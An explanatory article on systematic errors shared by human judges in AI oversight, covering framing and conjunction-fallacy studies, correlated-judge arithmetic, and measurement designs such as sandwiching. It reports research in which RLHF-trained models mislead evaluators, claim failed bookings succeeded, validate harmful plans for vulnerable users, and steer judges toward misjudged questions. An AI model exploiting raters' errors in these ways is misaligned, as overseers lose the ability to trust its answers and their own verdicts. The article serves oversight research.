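# Systematic human errors that AI systems could exploit in oversight

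## Why asking again does not correct an error that judges share

In AI oversight, a systematic human error is a mistake that the people checking AI systems make in the same direction each time. Developers train these systems partly on human verdicts about their output, and rely on further verdicts to decide whether a system is safe to release. Collecting more verdicts helps when judges err at random, but not when most of them make the same mistake on the same question, because the new verdicts repeat it. Training on those verdicts can lead a system to depend on the mistake.

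### How a verdict becomes a reward signal

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A system writes two answers to the same request, and a judge picks the better one. A judge is anyone whose verdict helps to train or check the system, and a rater is a judge who scores many outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these picks to predict which answer a rater would prefer. The system then trains to raise the reward model's score, which is called the reward signal. All the information about quality in that score comes from raters' approval, so if raters reliably approve of a certain kind of bad answer, the score rises for answers of that kind.

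People also select training data, audit systems and supervise them in use, as *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes. The paper puts biased, context-sensitive judgement first among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Psychologists have studied such biases for decades, mostly in choices between simple options. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that researchers have rarely applied that work to open-ended text, which is what raters mostly read.

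Errors that human judges share may persist even as developers replace human raters with AI ones, because people still write the principles that an AI rater applies or pick the examples it learns from. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an oversight process that still ultimately depends on human judgement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the shift to AI raters as a reason to trust human feedback less as a corrective.

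The harder problem is that an AI system may know more than its judges. A rater often cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge such work correctly anyway. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the idea these methods share, which is to reduce a hard question to easier ones that people judge reliably. For example, two AI systems might argue opposite sides while a person decides between them. These methods assume that people get the easier questions right. The agenda lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as reasons why they might not. Some of these matter more than others, because combining the judgements of a hundred raters tends to cancel out a prior peculiar to one of them but does not remove a bias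 that all hundred have.

### Two classic findings

In the framing effect, people reverse their choice when the same options are worded differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students read the same story, but with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the certain option.

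The two versions describe identical outcomes, so the gap of 50 percentage points comes from the wording alone. There is no ground truth to check the answers against, because how much risk to take with lives is a matter of values. But someone who asked the question both ways would get opposite majorities and know that something was wrong, though not which majority to believe.

The conjunction fallacy is harder to catch. It breaks one of the simplest rules in probability theory, that two things together cannot be more probable than one of them alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, an outspoken, bright 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active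 in the feminist movement. They found that 85% chose the second option, though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Reversing the order of the options made no difference.

They then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey the rule. The table gives the results. It also includes a second problem, in which students estimated how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one.

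| Version of the question | Respondents | Gave the impossible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: which is more probable? | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Linda: rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Linda: "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", rated against the conjunction | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Linda: which would you bet on to win $10? | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
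| Linda: rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |
| Health survey: estimate percentages | 147 undergraduates | 65% |
| Health survey: percentages, after first estimating the share of men over 55 | 159 undergraduates | 31% |
| Health survey: estimate counts out of 100 men | 117 undergraduates | 25% |
| Health survey: counts, after first estimating the number over 55 | 360 undergraduates | 11% |

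Showing people the correct argument did little to correct the error in the Linda problem either. Of 58 students who read a correct argument based on the conjunction rule and an incorrect one based on Linda's resemblance to a feminist, 65% found the incorrect one more convincing. The failure is not universal, since 76% preferred the correct argument in a problem about rolls of a die. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge how well the description fits instead of how probable each option is, and "feminist bank teller" fits better. People more easily see that one class includes the other when they count how many in a group of 100 men belong to each.

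Expertise in the subject did not prevent the error. When internists ranked the likely symptoms of a patient with, for example, a blood clot in the lung, on average 91% ranked the combination of an unlikely symptom and a typical one as more likely than the unlikely symptom alone. Statistical training helped only in some conditions. The error rate fell to 36% when people with such training rated the two statements side by side, but 85% of doctoral students in decision science still made the error when they ranked eight statements about Linda that included those two. Ordinary evaluation work looks more like the ranking task, because nobody puts the two statements that contradict each other side by side.

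People may have misunderstood the question, taking "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman asked the physicians about this kind of misreading, and 60 of the 62 who answered said that they had read the symptom as one among possibly several. They also ran a version without the word "probable", in which 260 students chose a sequence of die rolls to bet on. Of those playing for real money, 65% picked a sequence that contained a shorter one also on offer, and so could never win unless the shorter one did. Other psychologists have continued to argue that much of the effect comes from what words like "probable" mean in conversation, and that counts help because they settle the meaning. The dispute matters for the remedy, since rewriting the question can fix a misreading but a flaw in reasoning needs a different fix. But if nearly every judge misreads a question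 in the same way, their verdicts are still wrong together, and the reward signal is as bad as if they had shared a flaw in reasoning.

Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to bring out the error, as they acknowledge, so these rates do not estimate how often people err in general. The experiments do show that a large majority can hold to a wrong answer despite several honest attempts to word the question better.

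### A working definition

Suppose an overseer asks a pool of judges a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Let p(r) be the chance that a judge from the pool answers correctly when the question has wording r. The error is systematic when p(r) is below one half for every wording the overseer would think to use.

The undergraduates' chance of a right answer about Linda was 15%, 18%, 43% and 44% across the four versions (counting everyone who did not break the rule as right), so their error is systematic on this definition. Whether the error in the health survey is systematic depends on the overseer. One who only ever asks for percentages has a 35% chance of getting a right answer, while one who thinks of asking for counts has a 75% chance. The framing effect does not qualify, because whichever programme one takes to be right, a majority chooses it under one of the two wordings.

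Whether an error counts as systematic therefore depends on who is judging and on what the overseer can think of. This is deliberate, because a wording that would have fixed the problem is no use if nobody tries it. The threshold of one half matters because it separates the questions on which more votes help from those on which they do harm, as the arithmetic below shows. For numerical estimates, the equivalent is an error with the same sign in every version.

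The definition also shows why agreement is weak evidence that judges are right. Judges who are right 90% of the time under every wording and judges who are wrong 90% of the time under every wording give equally steady answers, so an overseer without ground truth cannot use steadiness to tell them apart.

### Four ways of asking again

The error in a single answer can be treated as the sum of four parts. The first is momentary noise, which would be different if the judge answered again tomorrow. The second is the judge's own bias, which other judges do not share. The third is the effect of the wording, which pushes most readers in the same direction. The fourth is the error that remains for most judges under any wording the overseer tries. Each way of repeating a question reduces only some of these parts.

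Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked the same people for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, so some of the error was noise. But an immediate second guess helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from a different person. A second guess three weeks later helped about a third as much, presumably because people had forgotten some of what led them to their first answer. Averaging a person's guesses cannot remove an error caused by something they believed both times.

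Giving people time to look things up does not reliably correct shared errors, and can make them worse. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw a long answer from GPT-4 and could then research its claims online. After the research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the incorrect ones. The questions were hard for laypeople and the model is now old, but the research was far more thorough than most raters could manage.

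**More people.** Different people bring different leanings, and these average out along with the noise. How far this goes depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. Suppose n judges each estimate some quantity, that each judge's error has variance σ² across questions, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is 1/n² times the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n−1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². So

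Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

The second term shrinks as judges join, and the first does not depend on n at all. With independent judges (ρ = 0) the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent judges who would do as well as the n correlated ones:

Effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

If the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, is 0.3, a figure chosen for illustration, 10 judges are worth 2.7 independent ones and 100 are worth about 3.3. The limit is 1/ρ, so even a million judges are worth only about 3.3. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 makes 100 judges worth about 9.2. Someone with a budget for a hundred raters would therefore gain much more from finding raters whose mistakes differ than from hiring a thousand more of the same kind.

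Even this is somewhat optimistic, because a correlation only measures errors that rise and fall together from one question to the next. If every judge overrates every answer by the same amount b, the correlation is unaffected, but the expected squared error of the average becomes the variance above plus b², a term that adding more judges does not reduce.

Voting makes the point more starkly. Take 101 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time on a question. The majority is right about 98% of the time. If each judge is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. The same machinery that turns modest competence into near certainty turns a modest shared leaning into near-certain error. For the betting version of the Linda problem, where 44% of undergraduates chose correctly, a majority of 101 such students would be right in only about 11% of polls, so that one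 student picked at random would be a much better guide than the vote. (Some voting rules can beat the majority in such cases, by using more information than the votes.)

A majority vote can fail to correct shared errors even when judges have a good average record. If each judge had a 60% chance of being right on every question and their errors were independent, a vote of 101 judges would be right about 98% of the time. But suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on 60% of the questions and only 30% of the time on the other 40%, which still averages to 60%. The vote will then get nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so it will be about as accurate as a single judge. It removes nearly all of the random error but leaves all of the systematic error. It also makes the wrong answers look well supported, because about 70% of judges choose each one. Training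 can make this worse by pushing a system's output towards the questions that judges get wrong.

Rewording a question can reduce only the part of an error that the wording caused. If two versions push judges in opposite directions, as in the disease problem, asking both reveals the effect, and averaging the answers may cancel some of it. Rewording does not remove an error that every version causes, and a new wording can also introduce a bias of its own. "Bank teller" and "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" describe the same set of people. Yet when Tversky and Kahneman had different students rate the statements about Linda on a nine-point scale, the longer one averaged 3.9 and the plain one 3.3, because mentioning feminism made the statement sound more like her.

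*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, considers a procedure that can consult a human only by asking questions. The procedure can overcome noise in the human's answers by sampling enough of them, but if the human is systematically wrong on a question, it has to ask different questions. This demands more than rewording, because the new questions must establish the same fact and be ones that people answer correctly, and someone has to find them without knowing where the errors are.

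Splitting a question into smaller sub-questions is the most promising way to find such a route, and much of scalable oversight relies on it. In the health survey, asking first for the share of men over 55 cut the error rate from 65% to 31%, without any teaching or hint about the rule. Splitting removes a shared error when judges get the parts right but combine them wrongly.

Splitting a question into parts can create an error where there was none. In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions and told them to look at both before choosing. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) took the sure gain and the risky loss. Each choice looks reasonable by itself, but together they amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing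 $760. The opposite pair amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the gamble wins or loses. When 86 other students saw the combined options written out, all of them chose the better one. Real payoffs produced a pattern similar to the first in another group.

Even when judges get every part of a task right, someone still has to combine the results. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which considers AI agents doing safety research under human review, warns that people could combine individually correct findings into an overconfident assessment of safety. Its online version adds that breaking up the task may not help, because existing oversight methods have no good way to add up correlated evidence. The formula for judges also applies to findings. Ten studies whose errors correlate at 0.3, perhaps because they share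 a dataset or came from copies of one model, provide only as much evidence as 2.7 independent studies. A reviewer who checks each one carefully but counts them as ten independent studies will be far too confident.

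## How an AI system comes to exploit shared errors

A shared error does limited damage when judges' verdicts do not affect the answers they see. If judges misjudge one such answer in a hundred, their error rate stays at about one percent. Training on their verdicts removes this limit because it moves a system's output towards whatever judges score highly, including some wrong answers.

### Approval and correctness

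Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems that the AI company published in 2025, describes the situation with two rewards. R is the reward that training uses, for example whether human judges consider an answer correct. R* is the reward that developers would use if they could, for example whether the answer really is correct. On hard questions nobody can compute R*, so developers fall back on R. Any answer's score is then the sum of what the answer is worth and how much judges overrate it:

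R = R* + (R − R*)

A system can score higher by giving better answers or by giving answers that judges overrate. Suppose judges correctly score an honest answer at 0.7, but give a fabricated answer 0.8 when it should get 0.2. Training then favours the fabricated answer.

Some gaps between R and R* are harmless in training. If judges overrate every answer to a question by the same amount, the better answer still wins, although the scores would still mislead someone who used them to decide whether the system is good enough to release. Errors that are larger for some answers than for others are harmful because they can change which answer wins. Anthropic is most concerned about a model that can predict R − R*, meaning that it understands human error well enough to tell which wrong answers people will accept. The company compares it to a student who is cleverer than the teacher and learns to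 write whatever gets high marks, even when the student knows it is flawed.

### Three routes to exploitation

An AI system can learn to exploit its judges' errors through reinforcement alone, without representing the judges or their weaknesses. The system produces varied answers, the judges approve some wrong ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people compare recordings of its attempts. The hand ended up between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. The network that controlled the hand had no information about the people except which attempts they preferred.

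A system can also exploit an error by deliberate choice, when it represents an answer as false but gives it because judges will approve of it. This requires a usable model of R − R*, but it can work the first time a question comes up. Reinforcement can strengthen an error only after the system has made it by chance. Deliberate choice may also be easier to detect. Anthropic suggests that honest answers might have a common structure inside a model, which would let overseers catch a system that gives answers it represents as false, even if they cannot judge the answers themselves. A system that learned a wrong answer through reinforcement may contain no better answer for overseers to find.

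A system can also influence which version of a question the judge sees. An overseer can notice the framing effect in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem by trying both wordings. But if an AI system writes the question, judges may see only one wording, and the system's choice determines which programme most of them pick. The system can therefore exploit this error even though it does not count as systematic.

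### What selection does to a rare error

Suppose a system generates n candidate answers independently, and the one that judges rate highest is selected. Each candidate has a 1% chance of being a wrong answer that judges rate above every correct one. The chance that none of the candidates is such an answer is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that one is selected is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table gives this probability for the 1% case and for an error that is ten times rarer.

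| Number of candidates | Winner is wrong (1% per candidate) | Winner is wrong (0.1% per candidate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

Making the error ten times rarer has limited benefit, because choosing from ten times as many candidates brings the failure rate back to where it was.

More judges help only if their errors are independent. Suppose the 1% came from individual slips, and a wrong answer could win only if every judge on a panel slipped on it. With two judges, the chance per candidate falls to 0.01%, and the best of 100 candidates is wrong about 1% of the time. With three judges, it is wrong about 0.01% of the time. But if the judges share the error, they all slip on the same answers, and the chance that the best candidate is wrong stays at 63% for a panel of any size.

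RLHF gradually shifts the system towards answers that score well, rather than keeping only the best of 500. Developers usually also add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits how strongly training can select for high scores. Still, a training run scores a very large number of sampled answers, and it also favours those that evaluators overrate. The example also assumes that the system produces the overrated answer at least occasionally, because reinforcement cannot strengthen a behaviour that never occurs.

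### Would a system learn its raters' errors?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on catastrophic risk from AI, claims that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, the best predictor of their ratings also predicts their errors, and a system that maximises the predicted rating will seek out cases where people mistakenly give high ratings. He concludes that perfectly learning and maximising human ratings would be fatal.

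One objection is that neural networks tolerate a lot of bad data, so biased ratings should make a system only a little worse. A network can learn to read handwritten digits even when each image has twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is still slightly more common than any wrong one.

The usual reply is that this tolerance mostly concerns random noise, as the digits example shows. Twenty random labels spread over ten digits come to about two for each. The correct digit also has the genuine label, so it leads by three to two, and a network that learns the most common label learns the right one. Suppose instead that raters tend to mistake sevens for ones, so that the 21 labels on a typical seven include three sevens, four ones and 14 labels scattered over the other digits. Just as many labels are wrong as before (18 of 21), but the network learns to read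 sevens as ones. When a question has only two possible answers, the most common label is the one with more than half of the labels, which is also the threshold in the definition of a systematic error, so the tolerance ends exactly where errors become systematic.

Errors also do less harm when a system is trained to fit labels than when it is trained to maximise a score. A classifier's accuracy depends on typical inputs, so mistakes on 1% of them lower it by one percentage point. Training to maximise a score moves a system towards the highest-scoring answers, so errors in scoring 1% of answers can determine nearly every result, as the table above shows.

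A better argument for optimism is that language models get most of their abilities from predicting text, and RLHF only adjusts them afterwards. The penalty for moving too far keeps the adjusted model close to one that already behaves acceptably. Stiennon and colleagues varied this penalty in 2020 when they trained a system to summarise text. As they weakened it, the reward model's score kept rising, while people's actual preference for the summaries rose at first and then fell. A moderate amount of training against an imperfect reward was therefore useful. Pessimists answer that text from the internet also teaches a model what people fall for, so even a small adjustment might draw on that knowledge. Arguments of this sort cannot settle how much a system would learn of its raters' errors, which depends on how predictable the errors are and how hard developers optimise. (Experiments that train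 a strong model on a weaker one's labels test part of this, by measuring how many of the weaker model's mistakes carry over.)

People disliked the over-trained summaries, which means the training had exploited flaws in the reward model that the raters did not share. Overseers can catch such failures by looking at the output. Failures are more worrying when the output also fools people.

### Training on approval

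In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for that failure on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice, and in the other, it wrote a program. They trained models with 7 billion parameters, small even at the time, to score well on stand-ins for human approval. For the stories, they used two reward models, a "task-specific" one trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and a "general" one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the output of different models. For the programs, the stand-in was passing the two simplest tests. Afterwards, 35 experienced readers judged the story answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes each.

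Training barely changed how often the models were correct. What it did to the human evaluators appears below.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
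| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

An error rate of 58.5% on two-choice questions is worse than chance. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The programming task also gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that raters' errors can be described compactly. Evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the two-test rule but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. Two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, so a rule that fits in a few lines predicted a verdict almost as well as a second evaluator's verdict did. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that had identified deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly in earlier work. It did no better than chance on these models, which would fit with their behavior coming from reinforcement rather than deliberate choice.

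Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the main result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that training had cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to fewer than 500. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. The model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could not identify it, so they could only reward arguments for being persuasive.

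They then reran the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model, the full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they put the shortened stories back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found that training had truncated roughly a third of the programming problems, but did not test the effect of fixing this. Wen's team told them that the limited information was intentional, since real evaluators often lack information too, but the published paper does not mention this.

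The failed replication leaves little reason to think that ordinary RLHF made these models misleading. But the evaluators did approve more wrong answers after training, so the replication does not restore confidence in them. Neither version of the experiment reproduces the situation that matters most for scalable oversight, in which the system can find the right answer but the judge cannot check it. The system and the judge both lacked the story in the original experiment and both had it in the rerun. The rerun suggests that training leads to honest work when that is the easier way to get a high score, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the judge cannot tell honest work from a good imitation.

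Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they point out that production systems have already done so after training on user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied that kind of training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small model that already had safety training (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) on thumbs-up and thumbs-down verdicts from other language models playing the users. Within a few rounds, it learned to endorse harmful plans when users wanted support for them. It also learned to report failed bookings as successful, since the users could not see the booking tool's error message.

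The bookings are a clear case of shared error, because no user could see the message and so all of them misjudged the answer in the same way. In the conversations that resembled therapy, few users shared the error. The researchers made only 2% of users vulnerable, meaning that they rewarded harmful validation. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and behaved normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would hide most of the problem. A panel of randomly chosen judges would outvote such a minority, but with user feedback only one person judges each answer, and a system that can tell who that person is can fit its answer to their error.

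Two remedies were only partly effective. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could falsely reassure developers. Removing conversations that an AI judge flagged worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When Williams and colleagues gave the models a private scratchpad, some of the reasoning looked strategic, but most of it justified whatever training had rewarded. It may therefore be hard in practice to distinguish reinforcement from deliberate choice. The experiments do not establish how many real users would reward such answers, and the researchers call one of the four settings unrealistic.

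### Systems built to influence people

These training experiments test whether exploitation emerges when nobody wants it. Other researchers have deliberately built systems to influence people, which shows how much there is to exploit. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted a small neural network to records of people's choices so that it predicted what a person would do next. They then trained an adversary against this model and tested it on new participants.

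In one task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary decided in advance which square would give a reward on each turn, aiming to make people prefer one of them. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. The 157 participants still chose the target square 70% of the time. In another task, an adversary that traded money with participants over ten rounds earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. A version with a different goal produced more equal earnings.

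The model of people behind these results had at most ten internal units, so the regularities it captured were simple. They were also specific to people. In a simulation, an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm would have pushed people to choose the target only 58% of the time. The results are fairly direct evidence that a system can learn human weaknesses from ordinary behaviour and use them on strangers. But the participants were learning from rewards that the adversary controlled, not checking whether a claim was true, and they had no colleague or reference work to consult. The adversary also did worse on real people than on the model (70% against 76%), perhaps because the two groups of participants differed.

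*Learning to Lie* (2025) found something similar in a setting closer to office work, where teams of people answered questions with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant behaved normally for ten rounds and then worked against the team for fifteen. An assistant that used a model of the team learned from data lowered scores significantly below the level projected from the first ten rounds, but one that used a model based on a theory of human cognition did not. The experiment had only 25 teams, and it compared their scores with this projection rather than with an unattacked control group.

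An AI system has far more ways to influence someone in a conversation than in a choice between squares. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how well recent AI systems and expert persuaders changed participants' views in 18,978 text conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Randomly recruited laypeople shifted agreement by 4.7 points compared with a chat about something else, and elite competitive debaters shifted it by 8.3. The AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics and had spent about eight paid hours on research.

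The debaters then had about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It normally produced replies of nearly 300 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 50 words per reply at the speed of a human writer, its lead vanished. In a final experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers did.

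Policy positions have no ground truth, so a shift of opinion is not an error, and this study does not show that the AI could talk people into false verdicts. The participants also did not have the job of checking anything. The result about speed and length may be the most useful for oversight, because designers of a judging procedure can limit both. Limits would not make judges immune, though, since the restricted AI matched the coached debaters, who still moved opinion by 9.7 points.

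An earlier quiz experiment used questions with right answers and paid participants for answering correctly. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Claude was more persuasive whether it argued for the right answer or a wrong one, and participants' accuracy rose or fell accordingly. Claude's influence faded over repeated interactions, but the human persuaders' influence did not. If this holds more widely, raters who see hundreds of outputs from the same system may be harder to sway than newcomers.

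Results also depend on the format and the model. In *This House Debates AI*, the older Llama 3.1 405B won about half (51.2%) of 100 formal debates against experienced human debaters. But a model does not seem to need to be very large to persuade people. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) summarises research with nearly 77,000 participants, in which small, widely available models became as persuasive as very large ones after suitable training. Overseers therefore cannot assume that a small model's arguments are harmless.

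### Which questions reach the judge

An AI system can get wrong verdicts by changing which questions a judge receives, as well as by persuading the judge to answer a given question wrongly. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue until the dispute depends on questions that a person can answer, and their moves determine which questions those are.

Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI distinguishes two mixes of questions on which judges' error rate could be measured. The natural distribution is the mix people ordinarily receive, and the induced distribution is the mix they receive once the debaters have trained to win. Irving warns that these can be very different, because trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions, most of them from the small share that people get wrong.

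Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, always the same ones. If half of the questions they receive come from that 1%, they are wrong half the time. The judges are no worse than before, and a test on ordinary questions would still show a 1% error rate. An AI system can cause this shift in questions without intending to. The wrong side can win a debate that ends on a question people misjudge, so training reinforces whatever behavior led to that question.

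In principle, an overseer could contain this by limiting how far the mix shifts. If no question is more than k times as common in the induced mix as in the natural one, an error rate of ε on ordinary questions can grow to at most kε. With an ε of 1%, a k of 5 keeps the error rate at or below 5%, while a k of 50 allows the 50% error rate in the example. But training may produce questions that nobody would ordinarily ask, and then no finite k holds. Debate rules that tolerate errors on a fraction ε of questions face the same problem, because that fraction has to be defined over a particular distribution μ of questions.

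Error rates can depend on the order of questions as well as their mix. In another of their experiments, Dezfouli and colleagues had people press a key whenever a common symbol appeared and hold back when a rare one did. Their adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared, but it could not change how often each symbol appeared or see how anyone responded. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is modest, and these were lapses of attention rather than mistaken beliefs, but error rates measured for each type of symbol in the random condition would have underestimated errors in the adversary's sequence. People who judge a long series of questions might be open to the same effect.

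Overseers can observe the induced distribution, which is one practical advantage it has over the natural one. They can record the questions that trained debaters ask people and measure the error rate on those questions, if they can establish the right answers. The measurement holds only for those debaters. If the overseers correct the errors they find and train again, the debaters may move to different questions, and someone has to measure the error rate again.

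## How to measure shared error in human judgements

To measure how often judges are wrong, researchers need questions with known answers. Nobody can reliably answer the questions that matter most to overseers, so researchers instead test judges who know less than the best available experts, on questions that are hard for the judges but not for the experts who mark their answers.

### Questions that experts can answer and judges cannot

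*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of this design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and called "sandwiching". The model knows more about the subject than one group of people, the non-experts, and less than another, the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts grade the results at the end. The non-experts are in a similar position to people overseeing a system that knows more than anyone, except that the experts can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

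In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with published answer keys. One set of four-choice questions came from practice exams, and the other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to look through. For each set, four people answered 100 questions unaided and another 100 with the help of a chat model. The team dropped a fifth person from each set who did far better unaided than the others and also beat the model. Anyone running a similar test should make the same check, because the test is meant to measure judges who don't already know the answers.

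Pooling the unaided answers improved accuracy less than it would have if people's errors had been independent. Individuals were right on 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions. If the questions were equally hard and errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, a simple vote of four such people would be right on about 74% of the exam questions and 62% of the story questions. The actual pooled answers, which gave more weight to confident people, were right on 66% and 50%.

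This shortfall could come from guessing as well as from shared errors. If all four people had known the answers to the same 31.5% of the story questions and guessed on the rest, each would have averaged 49%, and so would their vote, without anyone holding a mistaken belief. The participants' average confidence on the story questions was 38%, on a scale starting at 25%, so they probably guessed a lot.

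The results with the model's help are better evidence of shared error. The accuracy of the pooled answers rose to 78% on the exam questions and 86% on the stories. But the pooled confidence reached its maximum on 84 exam questions and 89 story questions. Of those answers, 19% on the exam and 12% on the stories were wrong, and these errors were not guesses. Each question had only one wording, however, so the experiment cannot show whether a different wording would have led the same people to the right answer.

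### Crossing items, wordings and judges

Finding that out takes a design that varies the wording and the judge separately:

1. Choose items (underlying questions) whose answers experts have established and which the judges find hard. Draw them from the mix of questions that the judges will face in real work, because an error rate holds only for the question distribution μ behind it.
2. Write several reformulations of each item before collecting any answers. Include negated and split versions as well as reworded ones, and have an expert confirm that every version tests the same fact.
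3. Recruit judges from the pool that will do the real judging, and divide them at random into as many groups as there are versions. Rotate the versions so that each group answers every item once. No judge then sees two versions of one item, which would invite them to repeat their first answer or to notice the contradiction.
4. Mark the answers and split the variation in them into parts due to the item, the wording, the judge and whatever is left over.
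5. Report the share of items on which most judges are wrong under most wordings.

In the invented example below, 40 judges answer three two-choice items. Each item has four wordings, and ten judges see each wording. The wording columns show the number of wrong answers out of ten.

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Error rate | Versions most judges get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
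| A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 25% | 0 of 4 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 50% | 2 of 4 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 90% | 4 of 4 |

Item A shows random error. About a quarter of judges get it wrong with every wording, and a majority vote would correct them. Answers to item B depend on the wording, so a larger panel would only make the result for each wording more certain. Item C shows a shared error, which neither more judges nor any of these wordings would correct.

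Splitting the variation starts with the judges who saw the same version. With each error counted as 1 and each right answer as 0, their answers have a variance of 0.146, pooled over the 12 versions. Part of this variance arises because some judges are more error-prone than others, which shows up in their total errors over the three items. If a judge's errors on different items were unrelated, the totals would have a variance of 3 × 0.146 = 0.439 among judges who saw the same versions. If the actual variance is 0.561, the excess comes from the covariance between a judge's errors on different items, which the variance of a three-item total counts six times. The judge part is therefore (0.561 − 0.439) / 6 = 0.020, and the remaining 0.126 of the 0.146 is the residual.

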